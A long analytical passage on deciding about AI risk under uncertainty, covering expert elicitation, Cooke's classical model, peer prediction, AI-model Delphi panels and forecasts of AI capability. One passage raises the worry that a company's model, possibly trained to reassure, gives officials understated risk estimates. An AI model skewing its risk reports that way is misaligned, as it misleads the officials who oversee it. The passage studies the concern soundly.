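In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that do some good, or at least no harm, even if the main assumptions behind them prove wrong. They want governments to fund research on how criminals actually use AI, require companies to report incidents, protect whistleblowers and help defenders adopt AI. The aim is *resilience*, the ability to absorb a shock and recover from it. They oppose *nonproliferation*, which means trying to keep powerful AI in few hands, partly because everyone would then depend on a few companies whose models could leak or fail.

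Some of the policies they favour would be unsafe under certain assumptions. They also want governments to promote open models, though they admit that this could make a superintelligent system harder to control. They would still promote open models, but cautiously, and be ready to change course.

Their 2026 essay for the institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, allows some precaution but requires stronger justification for a measure that responds to harm nobody has yet demonstrated, restricts people who would not themselves cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. So the safeguards in the opening example need a strong justification, because the ability is only a forecast and the company is not the attacker. But the AI Office would at least be acting under a law passed in the usual way.

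In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call advanced AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. They think the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast society is transformed, and that resilience is the most neglected defence. They also take seriously the possibility of AI automating AI research, and plan to test for it regularly to give early warning. They report that expert reviewers have so far rejected the research papers that AI agents produced.

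*What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026) argues for using the framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example through AI improving itself. A government that follows this advice still has to judge how likely such a break is, because new defences for hospitals and power grids take years to build.

### When the calculation itself may be wrong

A separate argument concerns very small probabilities. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, start from the fact that an expert's calculation gives the probability of a catastrophe *if the reasoning is sound*. Call the catastrophe X and sound reasoning A. The probability that the official needs is

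P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a company's risk model puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. There is a 1% chance that the model has a serious flaw, and if it does, the chance of disaster is one in a thousand. Then

P(X) = 1/1,000,000,000 × 0.99 + 1/1,000 × 0.01 ≈ 1/100,000

The total is 10,000 times the company's figure, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the company refined its model and got a figure of one in a trillion, the total would hardly change.

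A 1% chance of a serious flaw is not especially pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers if all got as much scrutiny as those in the top journals. They also cite hospital studies that found errors in 1% to 2% of doses, even though lives depended on the arithmetic.

Their main example is the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, a particle accelerator in New York State. Some people feared that it could create "strange matter" that would convert the whole Earth into more of itself. One influential analysis put the chance below two in a billion per year. Its argument had about 30 steps, so even a 1 in 10,000 chance of error at each step would give a 0.3% chance of an error somewhere. After the collider had been running for five years, two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. It relied partly on the Earth's survival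 so far, but nobody would be around to observe a planet that had not survived. The researchers' corrected estimate was even lower, under one in a trillion per year, so the original reassuring conclusion still seems to be right despite the flaw.

A later collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, raised fears about black holes. One of the physicists who studied its safety spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰, according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), but nobody can be that sure of having made no mistake.

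The same correction applies to estimates that disaster is almost certain. A model might put the chance of disaster at 99.9999% but have a 1% chance of being flawed. If the chance of disaster would be only 50% in that case, the overall chance of avoiding it rises from one in a million to about one in 200. Moderate estimates change much less. With a 1% chance of a flaw, a 5% estimate ends up between 4.95% and 5.95%, whatever the risk would be if the model were wrong. The chance of a flaw in a model of AI risk is probably much higher than 1%, but with so high a chance, the result depends mostly on what the official would believe without the model.

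A second argument helps if it could not fail for the same reasons as the first. If two independent arguments each have a 1% chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is one in 10,000. If the chance of disaster were still one in a thousand when both are flawed, the overall chance would fall to about one in ten million.

Correcting a risk estimate for the chance that its model is wrong has a drawback that Narayanan and Kapoor would point to. No model can be used to calculate its own chance of being wrong, or the risk if it is, so someone has to guess both. The corrected estimate of one in 100,000 is better than the original one in a billion, but it also depends more on personal judgment.

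### Urns with an unknown mixture

The economist Frank Knight, in *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), separated *risk*, where people can work out the probabilities, from *uncertainty*, where they can't. Knight's "risk" is narrower than the safety engineers' term. A champagne maker who knows how many bottles usually burst can treat the loss as an ordinary cost, but someone starting a new kind of business has no such figure. Most questions about unobserved AI capabilities are uncertain in Knight's sense.

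Those who treat probability as a degree of belief reply that a person can always be made to reveal a number by choosing between bets. Daniel Ellsberg, then an analyst at RAND, described in 1961 a case where this fails. An urn holds 90 balls. Thirty are red, and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown mixture. You draw one ball and can win $100. Ellsberg asked people to make two choices:

- Would you rather win on red, or on black?
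- Would you rather win on red or yellow, or on black or yellow?

Many people choose red in the first case and "black or yellow" in the second. No single set of probabilities fits both choices. Preferring red to black implies that black has less than a one-third chance. Preferring "black or yellow", which has a two-thirds chance, to "red or yellow" implies that "red or yellow" has less than a two-thirds chance, so black must have more than a one-third chance. Ellsberg reported that several thoughtful people kept to their choices after seeing the conflict, including Leonard Savage, even though Savage's own theory of rational choice rules out making both of those choices.

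People who choose this way prefer known odds to unknown ones. They can express that preference with *imprecise probabilities*, which replace a single number with a range. For a black ball, the range is 0 to two-thirds. For the three experts who gave 0.1%, 1% and 30%, an official might use 0.1% to 30%. Someone with that range would pay up to €0.10 for a ticket worth €100 if the model appears, would sell one for €30 or more, and would neither buy nor sell at prices in between.

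A range of probabilities is enough to decide whether to build safeguards only if the whole range is above or below the break-even point. On the earlier figures, the €50 million of safeguards pay for themselves if the chance of the model appearing is above 2.5%. They would be worth building if the range were 3% to 30%, but not if it were 0.1% to 2%. If the range were 0.1% to 30%, the expected loss they prevent could be anything from €2 million to €600 million, so the official would need another rule to decide.

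In 1989 the economists Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler proposed a rule that judges each option by the least favourable probability in the range. This rule matches the choices most people make in Ellsberg's urn experiment, and under it the official would build the safeguards. But it makes the decision depend entirely on the most worried expert's estimate. If an estimate of 30% is enough to justify a restriction and nobody can justify the estimate, Narayanan and Kapoor's objection applies to the top of the range just as it did to a single number.

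### Do the replies answer the point about justification?

Defenders of numbers often reply that officials can't avoid acting on some probability. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after engineers, who also had no large statistical trials, had warned against launching it. The paper argues that when doing nothing is one of the options, there is no alternative to rough and contested estimates. An official who rejects the €50 million of safeguards as not worth their cost in effect puts the chance of the dangerous model below 2.5%.

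This doesn't justify any particular number to a company that has to obey a restriction, but it does show that the government also owes an explanation to people who might die in an attack if it leaves them unprotected. A reader who commented on Narayanan and Kapoor's first essay objected that they confidently judge restrictions on AI development likely to increase the risk of extinction, even though they say nobody can estimate that risk. The reader also asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible, but not if it is high.

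Another commenter raised a difficulty for both sides. Policymakers need to know how much a measure would lower the risk, and a probability of doom doesn't show that. It is easy to say what would happen if nobody acted to stop an asteroid, but it isn't clear what "no action" would mean for AI, because companies already work on keeping their systems under control to satisfy customers who want products that follow instructions.

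A second reply is that words hide disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor complain that experts turn vague fears into numbers and policymakers turn the numbers back into vague fears. They mention Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, who considered a 15% chance of doom optimistic. But their best evidence of disagreement is an eightfold difference between the two tournament groups' median probabilities of extinction. If the groups had answered in words, both might have called extinction "unlikely", and nobody would have seen the difference. Numbers make it easier for the public to see and challenge what officials believe. They don't make those beliefs better founded, so this reply doesn't answer the objection about justification.

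The reply that numbers can be scored and corrected is stronger, but it doesn't cover every forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, could compare forecasters over 18 months because they had given figures. An official who relies on forecasts of AI capabilities can point to results like these, and the company can check them. This meets the demand for justification, and Narayanan and Kapoor accept it for milestones. Forecasts of extinction and the 20% chance of successful misuse can't be justified this way, because no comparable results exist.

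An official can sometimes justify a measure without defending any one probability, by showing that it is worthwhile even at the lowest estimate. The lowest of the three experts' estimates, 0.1%, gives an expected loss of €2 million. A measure that costs €100,000 and removes a tenth of the danger would save €200,000 on average, so all three experts should support it if they accept the other figures. Narayanan and Kapoor are stricter and want measures that help even if the risk is negligible. But a company that rejected this measure would have to argue that even the most sceptical expert's estimate was too high. The full €50 million of safeguards fails the same test, because it costs 25 times the expected loss.

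## How to tell who is an expert when the answers are unknown

An official who gets estimates of 0.1%, 1% and 30% from three experts could decide more easily if it were clear which expert judges best. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that anyone can tell. The mathematician Roger Cooke thinks an analyst can find out by also asking the experts questions with known answers. Other researchers have tried to score experts without known answers by comparing them with each other.

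### Where expertise can develop

Experience makes people more accurate in some kinds of work but only more confident in others. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein examined this difference in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (2009). Klein had studied fire commanders whose hunches saved lives, and Kahneman had studied professionals whose predictions were hardly better than guesses. They agreed on two conditions for trusting a professional's intuition: the work must contain regular patterns, and the person must have had enough practice, with prompt and clear feedback, to learn them. Chess meets both conditions. Stock picking fails the first because share prices have few patterns that an investor could learn, even with plenty of feedback.

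People can also learn the wrong lesson from feedback. Kahneman and Klein retell the story of an early twentieth-century doctor who seemed able to tell which patients were about to develop typhoid. The doctor checked by feeling their tongues, without washing hands between patients, and so gave them the disease.

A person can be an expert in one part of a job and not in another. Someone who tests AI models for hacking skill learns within hours whether a prediction about the next test was right. The same person may also have to estimate how many criminals would use the model, and may never learn whether that estimate was right. Kahneman and Klein's conditions for expert intuition are a reason to take the prediction about the test seriously and doubt the estimate about criminals, even if the tester feels equally sure of both.

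Testing experts is a better way to judge their accuracy than looking at their credentials. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, cite a review of six panels whose members rated each other's expertise. The ratings matched experience and publications but not accuracy. Weighting experts by how often other scientists cite them also gave poor results. In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock found that doctorates, long experience and access to secret information made almost no difference to how well people predicted world events. All these studies compared people who already knew the field, so they don't show that knowledge is useless.

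### Cooke's classical model

Cooke and two colleagues proposed a test in 1988, which Cooke later named the *classical model*. Experts answer two sets of questions. The target questions are the ones the official needs answered. The seed questions come from the same field, and the analyst knows the answers or will know them soon. For every question, an expert gives three numbers:

- the 5th percentile, which the truth has a 5% chance of falling below
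- the 50th percentile, or median, which the truth is equally likely to be above or below
- the 95th percentile, which the truth has a 5% chance of exceeding

The outer two numbers form a 90% range. An analyst can often put a one-off event in this form by estimating when it will happen. The company in the opening example gave a 5% chance of building its dangerous model within 18 months, so 18 months is its 5th percentile for how long that will take.

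Suppose an expert answers ten seed questions. If the 90% ranges are honest and accurate, about one true answer in ten should fall outside them. Colson and Cooke work out how surprising a worse result would be. The chance of three or more misses is 1 minus the chances of none, one and two:

1 − 0.349 − 0.387 − 0.194 = 0.07

| Misses out of ten | Chance that an accurate expert would do at least this badly |
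|---|---|
| 3 | 0.07 |
| 4 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.002 |

Statisticians call this chance a *p-value*. An analyst who dismissed everyone with three misses would dismiss 7% of accurate experts because of bad luck. The p-value is not the chance that this expert is accurate, which also depends on how common accurate experts are.

The full score, called *statistical accuracy*, uses the median as well. The three percentiles divide the possible answers into four intervals, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers. If M is the number of seed questions and s₁ to s₄ are the shares that actually fell in each interval, the analyst calculates

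2M × [s₁ ln(s₁/0.05) + s₂ ln(s₂/0.45) + s₃ ln(s₃/0.45) + s₄ ln(s₄/0.05)]

This is zero when the shares match perfectly and grows as they differ more. A standard table for the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts it to a p-value. With ten questions, the best possible result is one answer below the expert's range, four in each middle interval and one above the range, which scores 0.83. An expert with three answers below the range, two in each middle interval and three above the range scores about 0.002.

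Small differences in this score mean little. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) compares two imaginary experts who gave identical ranges for ten questions but different medians for four of them. The second expert's four medians were exactly right, yet that expert scored 0.39 while the first scored 0.83, because the formula counts a median that equals the truth as if the truth had fallen below it. Hanea and Nane recommend treating any score above about 0.05 as good.

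An expert could get a decent accuracy score by giving ranges so wide that they are useless. The second score, *information*, rewards concentrated answers. The analyst takes a range wide enough to cover everyone's answers and asks how far an expert's probabilities depart from an even spread across it. If r₁ to r₄ are the shares of that range taken up by the expert's four intervals, the information in one answer is

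0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

Suppose the question is what percentage of novices will complete a harmless laboratory procedure with a model's help, so the range is 0 to 100. An expert who gives 5, 15 and 25 divides the range into intervals that cover 5%, 10%, 10% and 75% of it, and scores 1.22. An expert who gives 5, 25 and 60 scores 0.37.

An expert's weight is proportional to their statistical accuracy times their average information. Experts whose accuracy is below a cutoff get no weight, and the analyst chooses the cutoff that makes the pooled answers score best on the seed questions. Within a study, information usually varies between experts by a factor of about three, while accuracy varies by factors of thousands or more, so experts can't make up for inaccurate ranges by making them narrow. Over many questions, experts maximize their expected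 score by stating what they believe.

One study used the method to estimate how much damage foreign species brought by ships had done to fishing and water supplies in the American Great Lakes. Nine well-qualified specialists answered 13 seed questions, such as the weight of fish landed in 2006, before the official figures came out. The best had a statistical accuracy of 0.45 and the worst about two in a billion. Only two experts got any weight, with 65% going to the best. The other had an accuracy of just 0.10 but got 35% for giving narrower ranges. Their pooled answers had an accuracy of 0.93, compared with 0.04 when all nine were weighted equally. The central estimates of the damage were similar either way, but equal weighting made the ranges 34% wider.

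### What the validation studies found

Colson and Cooke collected 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015 that used the method. Of the 320 experts, only 87 (27%) had a statistical accuracy score above 0.05. More than half scored below 0.005, and about a third scored below 0.0001. Bad luck can't explain this, since only about 5% of accurate experts should score below 0.05. In about a fifth of the studies, no expert scored above 0.05.

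Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, found that performance weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies. (The count is 31 in their 2018 paper, which considers only the most common version of the weights.) But this comparison used the same seed questions to set the weights and to judge them, which gives performance weights an unfair advantage.

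A proper test would check the experts' answers to the target questions, but analysts consult experts because the true answers are unknown. Researchers later learned those answers in two of 45 older studies and in none of the 33 newer ones. Colson and Cooke therefore set the weights with about 80% of each study's seed questions and tested them on the rest, repeating this for every such split. Performance weights scored better than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. They scored better because their answers contained about twice as much information, although their statistical accuracy was only about 75% of that for equal weights.

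The evidence has since grown to 49 studies and 530 experts. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, report that performance weights did better in 42 of the 49 split tests, again with more information and slightly lower accuracy. The advantage was large when the best expert was very good and small otherwise. For central estimates, averaging the experts' medians gave errors 1.65 times as large as those of the performance-weighted pool and 1.46 times as large as those of an equally weighted pool of full distributions. So most of the improvement came from asking experts for ranges and pooling the full distributions, which an analyst can do without any seed questions.

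Critics had suggested that experts differ only by luck, because one is tired or another happens to get easy questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by randomly shuffling each panel's answers among its members, 1,000 times per study. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than that of 95% of the shuffled panels. Luck alone would produce this result in two or three studies. Cooke and colleagues estimate that luck might be enough to explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the studies.

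This is good evidence that some specialists judge uncertainty better than others, though Cooke co-wrote all three papers. It is weaker evidence that ten or fifteen questions can identify those specialists. A 2018 study of melting ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 seed questions. There are 560 ways to choose 13 of those questions, and depending on the choice, seven of the experts could have anything from none of the weight to all of it.

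### Can known AI results test judgment about unknown ones?

According to Hanea and Nane, one of the classical model's main assumptions is that people who do well on the seed questions will also do well on the target questions. Seed questions work best when they ask for predictions in the same subject as the target questions, and worst when they ask about past events in a neighbouring subject. General knowledge questions, such as the population of Venice, are no use, because experts answer them no better than other people do, and experts' answers to them don't predict how well they will do in their own field.

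Sometimes seed questions can only come from a neighbouring subject. Analysts had no data on how a parasite would affect a species of oyster it had only recently begun to infect, so they used seed questions about the same parasite in another oyster and a related parasite in the same oyster. An unobserved AI capability presents a similar problem, but Hanea and Nane say that nobody yet knows how well experts carry their judgment over to a neighbouring subject. They also cite two studies in which people who were good at giving ranges for single quantities tended to be worse at estimating how quantities depend on each other, and risk modellers need both skills.

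The AI Office could write unusually good seed questions because it can require companies to hand over information, so it may know test results that outside experts have not seen. It could ask a panel how a new model scored on a hacking test, or how many novices completed a task in an unpublished trial. These questions would test whether an expert understands what current AI can do.

Seed questions would be less useful for identifying who can foresee a break in the trend. Suppose one result in 50 is far above what earlier models would suggest. A set of ten seed questions has an 82% chance (0.98¹⁰) of containing no such result. If it contains none, an expert who always extends the trend, with narrow ranges, will get more weight than one who leaves room for a jump, although the official's question may be about such a jump.

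Scores on the seed questions also can't show which of the two experts in the example who gave the lower chances, 0.1% and 1%, is better, because the classical model doesn't test estimates below the 5th percentile. The scores could count for or against the third expert, who said 30%, because someone who consistently expects progress too early will have too many true answers at the late end of their ranges.

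Colson and Cooke warn that predictive expertise may not exist where an outcome depends heavily on how people behave. Criminal misuse of a model is one such outcome. They add that decision-makers will reject the weights if they don't believe the seed questions are relevant. A company facing an expensive restriction would have a strong reason to call the seed questions irrelevant.

### Scoring experts against each other

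Seed questions take work to write, and for some subjects there are none. Lehmann (2025), in *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth*, reviews more than 25 ways to reward honest answers that nobody can check. These methods are especially needed for predictions about disasters. If a firm promises to pay someone next year for correctly predicting whether it will go bankrupt, that person has an incentive to say that it won't, because a bankrupt firm can't pay. A reward for correctly predicting a global catastrophe has the same flaw.

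The simplest method pays people when their answers match, but this discourages them from using what only they know. Lehmann gives the example of a person who recognises an animal in a photograph as an Iberian lynx. If most people would write "lynx", that person is more likely to be paid for writing "lynx" too.

*Reciprocal scoring* reduces this problem by randomly dividing forecasters into groups and rewarding each group according to how close its median answer is to another group's. Members can't easily collude with strangers, and a group's median is usually more accurate than one person's guess. If forecasters expect the other group to get close to the truth, their best strategy is to look for the truth too.

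Karger and colleagues tested the idea in 2021, in an experiment that Lehmann describes. They gave 1,284 people recruited online ten forecasting tasks. They paid some for accuracy, paid others for matching the forecasts of a team of superforecasters, and asked the rest for their opinions with no incentive. The people who tried to match the superforecasters were significantly more accurate than those with no incentive. But they knew they were predicting the forecasts of people with excellent records. Two groups of AI specialists predicting each other's forecasts would have less reason to assume the other group is right.

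*Surrogate scoring* replaces the missing answer with a guess based on the other forecasts, then corrects for how often such guesses are wrong. If the others give an event a 70% average chance, the program draws "yes" with 70% probability and treats it as the provisional answer. Suppose provisional answers are wrong a fifth of the time, and a forecaster says 80%. The forecaster's Brier score would be 0.04 if the event happened and 0.64 if it did not. When the provisional answer is "yes", the corrected score is

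(0.8 × 0.04 − 0.2 × 0.64)/(1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = −0.16

and when it is "no", the corrected score is

(0.8 × 0.64 − 0.2 × 0.04)/(1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.84

If the event happens, the provisional answer is "yes" 80% of the time, so the average score is 0.8 × (−0.16) + 0.2 × 0.84 = 0.04. Someone who knew the truth would have given the forecaster the same score. The calculation works only if the error rate is right, and the program has to estimate that rate from how forecasters agree and disagree across many questions.

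Surrogate scoring belongs to a family of methods called *peer prediction*. Others reward a forecaster for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague more often than they would by chance. Two people who each say "yes" to 90% of questions at random will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), so that level of agreement earns them nothing.

Wang, Liu and Chen (2019), in *Forecast Aggregation via Peer Prediction*, tested five such methods on 14 sets of old forecasts, whose outcomes they knew but did not use for the scoring. The sets had between 20 and 3,086 forecasters. For each question, the researchers averaged the forecasts of the top 10% of people by peer score, or of the top ten people if that was more. This lowered the average Brier score from 0.145, for a simple average of everyone, to about 0.11. All five methods did about equally well and tended to choose the same people. Of the forecasters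 whom all five placed in the top 30%, around 60% were actually in the top 30% for accuracy.

In one of the 14 sets, where the majority was right on only 62% of the questions, all five methods did worse than a simple average. Lehmann concludes that nobody should use any of the field's mechanisms in policy yet. Evidence that they make people more truthful is thin, and most are so complicated that participants can't see how honesty would benefit them.

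### When everyone makes the same mistake

Peer prediction relies on forecasters making independent mistakes. Formally, once you know the true answer, one person's forecast must not help you predict another's. If nine experts trust the same flawed hacking test and the tenth has found the flaw, the nine will agree and get high scores, and the tenth will look incompetent. Under reciprocal scoring, an expert who privately believes 40% but expects the other group to say 5% will score best by saying 5%.

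Seed questions can expose a mistake that all the experts share if the questions involve that mistake, because everyone's ranges will then miss the known answers. In some studies no expert passed, a warning that peer scores could not have provided.

Wang and colleagues advise caution with peer scores when forecasters have talked to each other, or when they are computer programs trained on similar data. An analyst who uses the IDEA protocol should therefore calculate the scores from the private first-round answers, although even those will contain some shared mistakes.

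### A survey question that changed its meaning

Asking experts to predict each other's views can confuse the people who write the questions as well as those who answer them. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which regularly collects forecasts from AI specialists, superforecasters and the public. In the first LEAP report, the institute stated that the average expert saw a 23% chance that AI progress by 2030 would best match a "rapid" scenario. But the institute had asked respondents what percentage of the panel would choose "rapid" as the best description in 2030.

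The pseudonymous writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, shows why the two can differ. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. The expert thinks 90% of the panel will choose "rapid" if it happens, and that 20% will choose it even if it doesn't. The best answer to the survey's question is then

0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 36%

An expert who answered 23% may think rapid progress is much less likely than that, or may have misread the question. One superforecaster on the panel admitted misreading the three-and-a-half-page description of the scenarios, and nobody can now tell how many others did too.

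The institute corrected the wording. It defended the design by arguing that people in 2030 may disagree about whether progress was rapid, but anyone can count the panel's votes and score the forecasts against them. It also pointed out that the report's main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of 18. titotal accepted much of this but wanted the survey to ask for the expert's own probability as well. That seems right, and it would add only one line to the survey. The votes could still be used to score the forecasters, and the official would also learn what the forecasters believe.

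### AI models in place of scarce experts

Some researchers have responded to the shortage of experts by putting AI models on the panel. *Scalable Delphi* describes a panel of five copies of one model, each instructed to answer as a different specialist, such as an analyst of malicious software or a researcher in AI security. They go through the usual Delphi rounds, and another copy of the model writes the summaries. An analyst can repeat the exercise whenever the evidence changes, whereas a human Delphi study usually takes three to four months.

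The researchers tested the panels on a kind of seed question, in which they hid one AI agent's score on a hacking benchmark and asked the panel to estimate it from other agents' scores. On three benchmarks, the estimates of GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.1 correlated with the true scores at 0.91 to 0.98 and were typically off by about 5 percentage points. Guessing the other agents' average score gave errors of 12 to 20 points.

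The panels seem to have relied largely on knowing which agents were strong. When the researchers removed the names of the agents and the benchmarks, the correlation became slightly negative on two benchmarks and fell to 0.30 on the third. The highest correlations also make the method look slightly better than it is, because one benchmark has three types of task, some much harder than others, and within a single type the correlation was only 0.71. The panels' stated ranges contained the true score in 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark, so the models were better at central estimates than at judging their own uncertainty. Most human experts in Cooke's studies also had trouble judging their uncertainty.

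For cyber risk, the researchers used AI panels to repeat the pilot in which two groups of security experts estimated how much AI would help criminals write malicious software. GPT-5.1's estimates differed from the first group's by an average of 5 points, and Claude Opus 4.1's by 13. The two human groups differed by 17. The AI estimates therefore look like ones experts could plausibly have given, but this doesn't show that they are right, because nobody knows which human group was right.

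A second comparison used the ransomware study. The AI panels' estimates were close to the human medians for most probabilities but often far from them for the number of criminals and attacks. They also put the size of ransoms far too low. According to the instructions, 30% of victims pay, and those who do pay $550,000. Most of the AI panellists had started from the product of these figures, $165,000. When the researchers stated clearly which quantity they wanted and reran the panel, GPT-5.1's estimate came within 6% of the human median. The LEAP team would have to ask hundreds of busy people again to do the same for its question.

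However, giving one model five personas does not produce five experts. On the ransomware questions, personas running on the same model differed by an average of 2.4 points before discussion and 0.5 after. The same persona on two different models differed by an average of 4.8 points before and 4.4 after. An analyst who wants a second opinion should therefore use a model from another company rather than another persona. Even then, peer prediction would reward the two models for any mistakes they share.

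A more serious worry is that an official who wants to know whether a company's model is dangerous might get the answer from that model or a closely related one. A developer that has trained its model to reassure users may also have trained it to give low estimates of risk, perhaps without intending to. A company could also try several models and instructions and submit the lowest estimate. An older model may have no good basis for estimating what a much stronger one could do, and the AI and human panels did disagree most on questions far from known results.

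Good scores on seed questions would not remove this worry, because a model could estimate benchmark results accurately and still understate the harm that follows from them. An official could reduce the worry by choosing the model and the instructions independently of the company, using models from several developers, and checking a sample of the answers with human experts. One advantage of AI panels for the classical model is that they can answer thousands of seed questions, so luck would hardly affect their scores. But the answers must be newer than the models' training data, or the test will measure memory.

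### What would settle the question

The main disagreement is about whether skill on questions with known answers (seed questions) carries over to questions without them (target questions). Someone could test this by asking a large panel both kinds at once and waiting for the missing answers. The seed questions might be about unpublished benchmark scores. The target questions should be less like the ones forecasters practise on. They might ask about the result of a trial in which novices attempt a harmless laboratory task using a new model, or the number of serious incidents that developers will report to California next year. Some target questions should have answers within months and others only after several years.

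Once the answers arrive, the organisers could rank everyone on both sets. With about 50 forecasters, a rank correlation of 0.24 or more would occur by chance less than one time in 20. If people who did well on benchmark scores also did well on the trials and incidents, officials would have a good reason to use performance weights. If the correlation weakened as the questions became less like the benchmarks, officials would know roughly where to stop trusting the weights. The data would also show whether peer scores or AI panels had picked out the same people or done better than equal weights.

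Even a strong result would not apply to estimates of the chance that a group succeeds in a biological attack, because there will be no series of known outcomes to check them against. Until someone does the test, an analyst can calculate the pooled estimate twice, once with equal weights and once with performance weights. If both estimates are on the same side of 2.5%, the break-even point for the safeguards, the official doesn't need to decide who the real experts are.

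## How earlier forecasts of unseen AI capabilities turned out

Since 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute has asked hundreds of specialists and superforecasters to predict AI capabilities that nobody had yet observed, and a few of their predictions can now be checked against results. AI mostly improved faster than they expected on tests and mathematical problems, but it helped beginners in a biology laboratory far less than they predicted.

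In the opening example, the 5% chance that a company builds a dangerous model is a forecast of a capability, and the 20% chance of successful misuse is a forecast of a practical effect. If forecasters regularly guess too low on capabilities and too high on effects, an official would need to raise the first number and lower the second.

### The 2022 tournament

The oldest of these forecasts come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, whose estimates of human extinction Narayanan and Kapoor criticised. The tournament ran from June to October 2022, just before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and included 80 experts and 89 superforecasters. Only some of the experts specialised in AI, because the tournament also covered nuclear war, climate change and pandemics.

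By mid-2025, 38 of the shorter-term questions had been resolved. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* (2025), the two groups were about equally accurate overall. Both underestimated AI progress, the superforecasters more so. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* lists the probabilities they had given to the outcomes that occurred. MATH is a set of competition mathematics problems, MMLU consists of multiple-choice exams in many subjects, and QuALITY tests the understanding of long texts.

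| What AI achieved by mid-2025 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Its best score on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Its best score on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Its best score on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| A gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad | 8.6% | 2.3% |

One surprise proves little. Someone who gives 43 different events a 2.3% chance each should expect about one of them to happen. Several surprises in the same direction look worse, and they seem to favour the experts strongly. If the three test scores were independent, they would support the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters' by

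(21.4/9.3) × (25/7.2) × (43.5/20.1) ≈ 17

to one. But they are not independent, because larger budgets and better training methods raised all the scores at once. If both groups simply failed to foresee how fast companies would improve their models, the three results count for little more than one, and the odds are closer to two or three to one. The groups' equal accuracy overall also suggests that the superforecasters made up the lost ground on other subjects.

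### A virology test that AI passed years early

For *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* (2025), the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. It asked for the probability that people would cause, by accident or on purpose, an epidemic that killed more than 100,000 in 2028. The median expert said 0.3%.

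The institute then described 13 things AI might be able to do and asked how each would change the estimated risk. One was matching the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert estimated that the risk would be 1.5%, five times the original estimate, if AI could do this by early 2026. The generalists gave similar answers.

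Most participants did not expect AI to match the virologists until after 2030. The institute and SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, then compared OpenAI's o3 with real teams and found that it had already matched the virologists by April 2025, within months of the survey. AI had probably also met a second of the 13 conditions, which was to give strong answers to long questions about biological threats.

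The two risk figures put a limit on how likely an expert could have thought early success was. Let c be the chance that AI would match the virologists by early 2026, and x the risk of an epidemic if it did not. Then

0.3% = c × 1.5% + (1 − c) × x

Since x can't be negative, an expert who gave both median answers was treating c, the chance of early success, as at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. To be consistent, that expert should have raised the overall estimate to 1.5% on learning of o3's result, unless other news gave reason to lower it.

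The survey also covered protections. The median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make a live influenza virus. That estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also stopped users from getting around their models' safeguards and the law required sellers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders. The experts expected these measures together to remove almost 90% of the added risk. Nobody has been able to check this figure, but it could still be useful to an official even though the experts were wrong about dates.

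### Two Millennium Prize Problems in one autumn

The Forecasting Research Institute launched its LEAP survey in 2025 with a panel of more than 300 experts, 60 superforecasters and about 1,400 members of the public. The experts include computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and staff of AI companies. On the question that Dan Mayland answered, about whether AI will solve or help solve a Millennium Prize Problem, the median expert gave a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040. The experts disagreed widely about 2040, with a quarter giving a chance of 30% or less and another quarter at least 81%.

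AI was central to solving two of the problems within about a year. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the standard equations for fluid flow can break down. They can, because part of an idealised fluid can begin to move infinitely fast. According to Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*, about 10,000 AI agents worked for 88 hours to find the proof, at a cost of several million dollars. They relied heavily on a strategy that the Madrid mathematicians Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Another model then took 17 hours to rewrite the proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step.

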